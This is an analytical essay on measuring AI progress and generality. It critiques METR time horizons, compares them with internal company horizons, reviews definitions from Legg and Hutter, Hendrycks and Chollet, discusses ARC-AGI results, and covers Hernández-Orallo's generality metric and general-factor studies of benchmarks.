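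An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. That is small compared with a trend of several years, but large when judging whether a given model has crossed a fixed threshold.

METR's decision to leave out failed human attempts is more debatable. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa agrees that including them would increase the measured task lengths, but defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He also concedes that METR's conventions involve judgment calls, and that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would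 raise human times by about 25%.

Errors that grow with task length could bias the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so such an error wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. His colleague Tom Cunningham points out that it could still distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

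The shortage of timed long tasks is the most serious weakness in the data. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

*how to game the metr plot* similarly criticizes the original set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, which covers six years and also appears in other collections of tasks.

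Nguyen and Fithian question whether difficulty rises steadily with human time. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight-line relation with a flexible curve and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. In their fit, tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

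The refit predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard model on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement was for systems from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also found that each system's estimated ability, once rescaled, matches METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be better evidence of steady growth in ability than of growth in hours.

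The warning about longer tasks is more relevant now. The relation between human time and difficulty may not stay straight beyond about a day of work. If it flattens again, a model could jump from a two-day horizon to a two-week one with little improvement, and METR's usual fit wouldn't show why.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The January figures in the table predate that correction.

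Kwa accepts much of this. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks had an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Horizons on the companies' own work

None of these criticisms concerns METR's choice of tasks. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The original paper found that agents do much worse on less structured, "messier" work, and data from inside AI companies now give some idea of how large that drop is.

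Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. He puts the leading 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

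Those ratios exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is a projection for the leading model of the time, whichever company made it, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Naam matches the projection to the models the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Impossible tasks could explain part of what remains. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but employees may give an agent a job that nobody could do as described. Suppose that 10% of the jobs in the earlier example are impossible. To complete 80% of all jobs, the agent must complete 89% of the possible ones, and its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to about 22. Its 50% horizon falls only from four hours to about three. A ratio based on 80% horizons is therefore very sensitive to a small share of impossible tasks.

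The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The gap is still more than tenfold, too large for uncertainty in the human times alone to explain.

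If the 12-minute figure describes the same agents, their 80% horizon is at least ten times shorter than their 50% horizon, compared with five times shorter in METR's data. Their success would then also fall more gradually with task length than it does on METR's tasks. Length would be a weaker guide to difficulty inside OpenAI, and the kind of task would matter more. Udinmwen's other figures also suggest that the kind of task matters, since the agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

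Naam also challenges the slope, the part of the trend that METR defends most firmly. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff gave agents harder work. Still, if the internal figures keep growing more slowly, the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how soon agents can take over research.

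Both companies say people are still central to the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says humans remain involved even where AI has automated some components. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a much shorter internal horizon, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's 46% counts only what agents finish alone.

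## Generality as the range of tasks a system can do or learn

In this section, generality means the range of tasks a system can do or learn. We can learn little about this range from METR's time horizons, because METR fits them to one collection of mostly software tasks. Researchers have variously defined generality as performance across all possible environments, coverage of a list of human abilities, and efficiency at learning new skills.

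Three imaginary systems help show where these definitions differ. The lookup table is very large and stores a good response for every situation its makers foresaw. The game player is good at 1,000 very similar video games. The weak assistant can do a wide range of tasks, from giving cooking advice to bookkeeping, but does none of them well.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The formal measure is

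Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

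Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Earning an extra 1% of the reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about 10,000 times as much to Υ as going from no reward to full reward in the more complex one.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, so they give simpler ones more weight. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's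 razor. The weights are a strange guide to usefulness, since a simple environment may be one that nobody cares about.

The effect is clearest for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it gets a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude program ranks higher because it can exploit some pattern in a huge number of simple environments.

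The game player does badly for the same reason as Deep Blue. If each of its games takes 40 bits to describe, all 1,000 together have about the same weight as one 30-bit environment. The weak assistant should rank well above the game player if "a little of everything" includes the simplest environments.

The lookup table could rank near the top, because Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its performance, not by how it works inside. Nearly all the weight belongs to a finite number of environments, and nearly all the reward in each one arrives within a finite number of steps. A large enough table could therefore list a good action for every history that matters and come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Nobody could build a table that large, but this practical limit doesn't answer the objection to the definition.

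Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, either. To be sure of K(μ), one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value but can never confirm that the estimate has reached it. A practical test could generate random programs as environments, try the agent in each, and weight the results by program length.

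K(μ) also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant matters little for very long descriptions, but environments with short descriptions carry most of the weight in Υ, and 20 extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a million. In a language where a single bit stands for chess, chess would have a weight of one half, and a Deep Blue that always won would score at least as high as any agent that always lost at chess. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can reorder agents. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the choice to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but they have no full solution.

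Even a perfect estimate of Υ wouldn't separate generality from task skill. An agent that earns a tenth of the available reward in every environment gets the same score as one that earns all of it in environments that carry a tenth of the total weight and none elsewhere.

### Coverage of human abilities

A fixed list of abilities is far easier to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten domains is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

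| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores. The best current models would probably score higher overall, though how much higher depends on domains such as memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

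The list has the advantage that psychologists settled the main categories before anyone applied them to AI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a system therefore can't pass by excelling only on a favorable subset. The list also leaves out autonomy, which helps measure generality separately. It covers breadth across domains but doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

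An average score can hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It gets nine points for speed, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. A system with zero on memory storage and full marks in every other domain would score 90 out of 100 despite having the same limitation.

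*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, overcorrects because a single zero makes the result zero, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. The objection to the arithmetic mean is weaker at the top of the scale, because a system with any gap can't reach 100. Below that, readers can still find the gap in the ten separate scores. Some researchers treat evenness across tasks as a property in its own right.

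I think the more serious difficulty is that psychologists designed these tests for people.

Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that tests for humans assume the test taker is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering common test questions. A person who solves a few reasoning puzzles can usually solve others, but a machine that solves the same few may not.

The lookup table can therefore get full marks if its makers foresaw the questions. The game player gets few points, mostly for reasoning and visual processing. With three points in every domain, the weak assistant would score 30, more than GPT-4.

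### Efficiency at learning new skills

Hendrycks's list mostly measures what a system can already do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

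skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a weighted average over some chosen scope of tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, including anything its designers built in. Experience is its practice and training data. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covered.

Two programs that reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, have equal task skill. But the faster learner is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense, unless its programmer wrote the winning strategy into it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such efficiency in learning is all we intuitively mean by intelligence. This doubt matters less for generality, which clearly includes learning unfamiliar tasks.

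Legg and Hutter agree that learning speed matters, but their definition leaves out how much computation a system uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the human.

The lookup table is not general under Chollet's definition, because its makers supplied every answer in advance and it never has to generalize. The game player's rating depends on how much training it needs to learn a 1,001st game. If it needs as much as it did for each of the others, it has 1,000 skills but little ability to learn. The weak assistant's poor results don't settle its rating, because a beginner who improves after two examples is more general, in this sense, than an expert who can't learn anything new.

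### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with the definition, Chollet introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so that differences in knowledge should matter as little as possible.

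Developers still found ways to increase skill by adding human knowledge, training data or computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. In 2025, the winning team trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's report that OpenAI's o3, trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

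The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models' training data now includes a lot of ARC material, by accident or by design. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation's staff noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colors ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't fully solve this problem, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those, so the private ones are no longer very new to the model.

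ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the designers deliberately made different from the public set. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the system's, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

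The best model scored 0.5% at launch. The table shows human results alongside the latest model results on the same tests, which come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | Human results | Best model results, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98%, by two people tested on the private puzzles | 98.5%, by several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | People could solve every task in trials with over 400 participants | 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 |
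| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten people completed each game | 81.2% in the standard scaffold, by Claude Fable 5.2; 100% in a provider's scaffold, by GPT-6.2 Astra |

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to. Only two of the ten people who tried a game had to finish it, although six or more finished many of the games. The baseline number of actions for each level also excludes people who failed it, which makes the baseline harder to beat. Even so, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

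The two scores for ARC-AGI-3 reflect a difference in memory. In the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's scaffold also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's scaffold at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% in the standard scaffold at its highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models used different scaffolds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol's score depended on the same features. Even without a provider's scaffold, though, scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months.

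It is harder to say how much of the improvement is generality. The scoring formula counts a system's actions within a game but not its earlier training, while Chollet's definition counts both. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar games could therefore look like a fast learner. The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

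Systems built for the competition show that a high score doesn't require broad ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to be good at much else. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on limited hardware, and credits many complementary choices in design and training. Some of the skill in such a system comes from its designer. In an early trial by the ARC Prize Foundation, a hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored zero on another game with or without the scaffold.

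These examples are weaker evidence against Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, general products that also write software and prove theorems. Their ARC results add good evidence that they can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

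### The problem of counting tasks

All three definitions need a set of tasks and a weight for each one, and both choices can change which system counts as more general. On a test made up of the 1,000 similar games and 200 kinds of office work, the game player passes 83% of the tasks, while an assistant that passes all the office work and none of the games gets 17%. If the testers count the games as one task, the test has only 201 tasks, and the game player gets 0.5% and the assistant 99.5%.

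Published lists of abilities also differ in what they include and how they weight it. One version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but uses five domains and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A chatbot with no body and a perfect score in the four cognitive domains would score 50% on that scale, while a system without a body can reach 100% on Hendrycks's scale.

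Measuring how much two tasks have in common could make the division less arbitrary. The ARC Prize Foundation checks whether one program that solves two games can be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, the games are probably too similar. This test catches only extreme cases. If each game needs 100 lines of code and the two solutions share 90 of them, a combined program takes 110 lines, which is 45% shorter than 200, so the games still count as different.

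A stricter method would count only the new code that each game requires. The 1,000 games would then need 90 shared lines plus 10 for each game, or 10,090 lines, about as many as 101 unrelated games. But the number of lines depends on the programming language, which is the reference-machine problem again. Other tests of similarity are reasonable too. An employer might count tasks by the wages people earn for them, and a safety inspector by the harm they could cause.

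Legg and Hutter considered choosing the tasks, and judging how broad and important each one is, among the most central problems in building an intelligence test. Their own formula calculates the weight of each task, but someone must first choose a reference machine and agree that simplicity should determine importance. Anyone who applies the phrase "significant generality" in the European Union's AI Act faces similar choices.

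The choice of weights doesn't always affect which system ranks higher. GPT-5 equaled or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's domains, so no weighting of those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights still affect the size of the lead, which can range from zero if only memory storage counts to 70 points if only on-the-spot reasoning counts. Dividing the domains more finely could reveal particular skills at which GPT-4 was better. When each system is better at some tasks, as with a chess program and a chatbot, the weights determine which one ranks higher.

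## Generality as evenness, measured apart from capability

Testers can avoid some of the trouble with counting tasks by sorting them by difficulty instead of by kind. In this section, generality means evenness. A general system solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, while a less general one solves some hard tasks and fails easier ones. Capability is a separate quantity, roughly how high that level is. The weak assistant from the previous section would be highly general in this sense if it could do every easy task and no hard ones.

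*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) begins with two systems that both average 62.5% on six tasks. The first gets partial marks on every task, and the second gets nothing on two of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues count the second as more general, even though its scores are less even across tasks (a variance of 0.203 against 0.016), because it does well on easy items and fails mainly on hard ones. The first fails at every level of difficulty because there is one kind of problem it can't do.

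### The agent characteristic curve

The method first gives every task a difficulty h, from 0 to a maximum q. The agent characteristic curve, ψ(h), is the share of tasks at difficulty h that a system solves. Item response theory uses a similar curve, but it estimates the difficulties from the answers and assumes the curve has a particular shape. In this method, the difficulties can come from the tasks themselves, such as the size of a maze, and the curve can have any shape.

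Two integrals from 0 to q summarize the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Ψ, the area under the curve, is the system's capability. M, the first moment, gives more weight to success on harder tasks. The spread S is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. For a given capability, M is smallest when the system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing above it. In that case M = Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Exchanging successes on easy tasks for successes on harder ones raises M and lowers generality.

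A normalized version allows comparisons between tests with different difficulty scales:

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

The four systems below all have a capability of 5 on a test with q = 10.

| System | M | S | 1/S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at 10 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
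| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves everything above difficulty 5 and nothing below | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty, M is half of 10²/2, or 25. Then 2M − Ψ² = 50 − 25 = 25, so S = 5 and γ = 1 − 25/25 = 0. The published formula for γ also includes a square root, which leaves 1, 0 and −1 unchanged but turns 0.67 into 0.82. The published averages below presumably include the square root.

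High generality makes a system easier to predict. If a perfectly general system solves one task, a user can infer that it can solve every easier task too.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also want evaluations to use the shape of the curve. Of two systems with the same average, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average can't predict how either will do on a different mix. But their formula for spread is different, and it again mixes generality with capability. It measures how far the solved tasks lie from their average difficulty, so a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a generality of 0.31, while one that solves everything up to 10 has 0.11. The more capable system gets the lower generality score, although neither system fails a task easier than one it solves.

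### Results on mazes, letters and images

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the 2021 measure to people, animals and programs. These are three of their tests, with the letter series shown both with and without the programs:

| Test | Participants | Average γ | Correlation between γ and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
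| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | Humans, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In the maze test, people tried to find a route through a grid that collected as many dots as possible. About 13% had a γ below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. But each person did just 23 mazes, so luck probably affected many of the scores. Luck would also push the correlation between generality and capability toward zero, so the correlation of 0.03 is weaker evidence that the two are independent.

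The letter series are the clearest example of the measure detecting a specialist. Participants had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a gap, and the difficulty of each series depended on the length and running time of a program that could generate it. Two of the programs tested looked for arithmetic progressions, in which letters advance through the alphabet by regular steps. Both had high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of this type and failed simple ones that followed other patterns.

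In the object recognition test, viewers saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. Humans had both the highest capability and the highest generality. The correlation of 0.92 between the two comes from only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experiment's design may have produced it. Guessing may also have affected the result, because with two choices a guesser is right half the time at every difficulty, which gives a γ of 0 unless the scores are corrected for chance.

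The paper reports 13 such analyses, whose subjects include rats, chess programs and systems that play video games. Apart from object recognition, every correlation between capability and generality was between −0.32 and 0.36. The two can therefore vary separately, at least in these populations, none of which included a modern language model.

### Specialists and guessers

A γ of 0 can describe very different systems. Suppose half the tasks at every difficulty are about chemistry and half are about law. A specialist that solves every chemistry task and no legal ones has a flat curve at 50%, and so does a system that gets each task right at random half the time. Both have Ψ = 5, S = 5 and γ = 0 on the scale above, but a user could rely only on the specialist, and only for chemistry.

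Repeating the test would separate the specialist from the guesser, because only the specialist succeeds on the same tasks every time. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the measure, counts a system as able to do a task only if its expected success is above a threshold, such as 70%. Under this definition, the guesser has no capability and the specialist's result doesn't change. This version needs many runs per task, but it probably matters less for current AI agents than for guessers, since METR's repeated runs of a task mostly either all succeeded or all failed.

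A specialist can also get a perfect score. A chess program may have a γ of 1 on a test of only chess problems. The same can happen on a broad test if difficulty correlates with subject. If all the easy tasks are arithmetic and all the hard ones are poetry, a pocket calculator solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it. Testers who want to detect specialists therefore need several kinds of task at each level of difficulty. This means they still have to decide what counts as a different kind.

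Even without specialists, γ can be a poor guide to usefulness. A system that solves 98% of the tasks at every difficulty has a γ of 0, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a γ of 1. Few people would call the second system more general in the everyday sense. If a system solves every task in a benchmark, the formula divides zero by zero, so testers can't use that benchmark to measure the system's evenness.

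### The choice of difficulty scale

Both measures depend on how testers assign numbers to difficulty, even when everyone agrees on which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo notes that switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. Suppose difficulty is based on how long a task takes a person. System A solves every task that takes up to an hour, and system B solves half the tasks of every length up to 16 hours. If difficulty is measured in hours, A has a capability of 1 and B has a capability of 8. If it is measured in doublings above one minute, A has a capability of 5.9 and B has about 5, so A is more capable on that scale.

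A's γ stays at 1 and B's at 0, but most curves lie between the two. A third system might solve every task of up to an hour but only half of those between one and 16 hours. Its γ would be 0.12 on the scale of hours and 0.75 on the scale of doublings. METR uses doublings, but Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, so neither scale is clearly right.

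γ also depends on the range of difficulties tested. The system that solves half the tasks up to difficulty 10 has a γ of 0, but this rises to 0.67 if testers add tasks from 10 to 20 that it can't do. The system hasn't changed, and its spread is still 5. Values of γ are therefore hard to compare unless the tests cover similar ranges.

Testers can also disagree about which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyzed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, and rated each flower's difficulty in two ways. The first rating was the share of the ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species. The second was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 with the first rating and 0.11 with the second, and the most general program also changed.

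This problem is serious for language models, which sometimes solve advanced mathematics but fail at tasks people find easy. Such a model looks uneven when the difficulty scale is based on human performance, but may look very even when the scale is based on the performance of other language models, because those models tend to share its weaknesses.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale with 18, for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 test questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. Roughly a tenth as many people should be able to answer a question one level higher. Zhou and colleagues then drew a separate curve on each scale for each of 15 language models, including GPT-4o itself and OpenAI's o1. To stop other demands from distorting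 a curve, they counted a question at level 3, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3.

The result is a profile of 18 abilities that doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It can distinguish a chemistry specialist from a guesser, and it predicts success on individual questions well. Some curves, such as the one for attention, were steep. Others, such as the one for social science knowledge, were much flatter, so the rated level on those scales was a weaker guide to whether a model would succeed. Someone also had to choose which 18 abilities to measure.

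Reducing such a profile to one number can mix generality with capability again. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, combines abilities in four domains into a measure of generality. The ordinary average is 5.33 for o1 and 3.90 for GPT-4o. The harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains, is only slightly lower, at 5.19 and 3.84, so both models are fairly even across the four domains. GPT-4o's smaller drop shows that it is slightly more even, but o1 gets the higher generality score because it is more capable.

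### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Much of the evidence for general ability in AI comes from comparing many models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a single underlying variable, the general factor, or g. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations among tests. Analysts start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, then find the factors that best reproduce those correlations. When there is just one factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between them should be 0.9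 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first and 64% in the second.

Early results differed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analyzed 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analyzed 591 and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

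Newer studies report a stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, but it used a related method, principal component analysis, on a small set of similar tests. The increase from 66% to 90% therefore isn't good evidence of a trend. The same paper reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, which is inconsistent with the range of 0.42 to 0.96 it gives elsewhere.

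Part of the common factor probably arises because these samples mix old and new models, or small and large ones. Among children aged five to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Size is a similar confounder for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that the comprehension factor in the study of 29 models correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

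### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The method estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together from the known scores.

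Models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. If one model takes tests 1 and 2 and another takes tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect them. Such links allow comparisons between models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks become saturated. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index gives each model one value for "general capability" and none for how uneven the model is, so it does not measure generality. Two models can therefore get the same index from very different results, which may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Epoch AI also publishes the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given index. The gaps between these expected scores and a model's actual scores would be better evidence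 of its evenness than the index.

### Why a common factor doesn't make a model general

The general factor describes differences within a population, so it can be strong even if no member is general in the sense of this section. Imagine five systems whose chances of answering a question correctly are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, whatever its subject or difficulty. Each system gets nearly the same score on every long test. The correlations between tests are therefore close to 1 and a single factor explains almost all the variance, yet every system has a γ of 0. Hernández-Orallo makes the same argument by adding different amounts of noise to a perfect system.

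The 2021 paper seems to disagree, since it says perfect correlations would imply perfect generality in every system. This is true of single pass-or-fail tasks, because each system would have to pass all of them or none, but not of average scores on whole tests, which most of the AI studies analyze.

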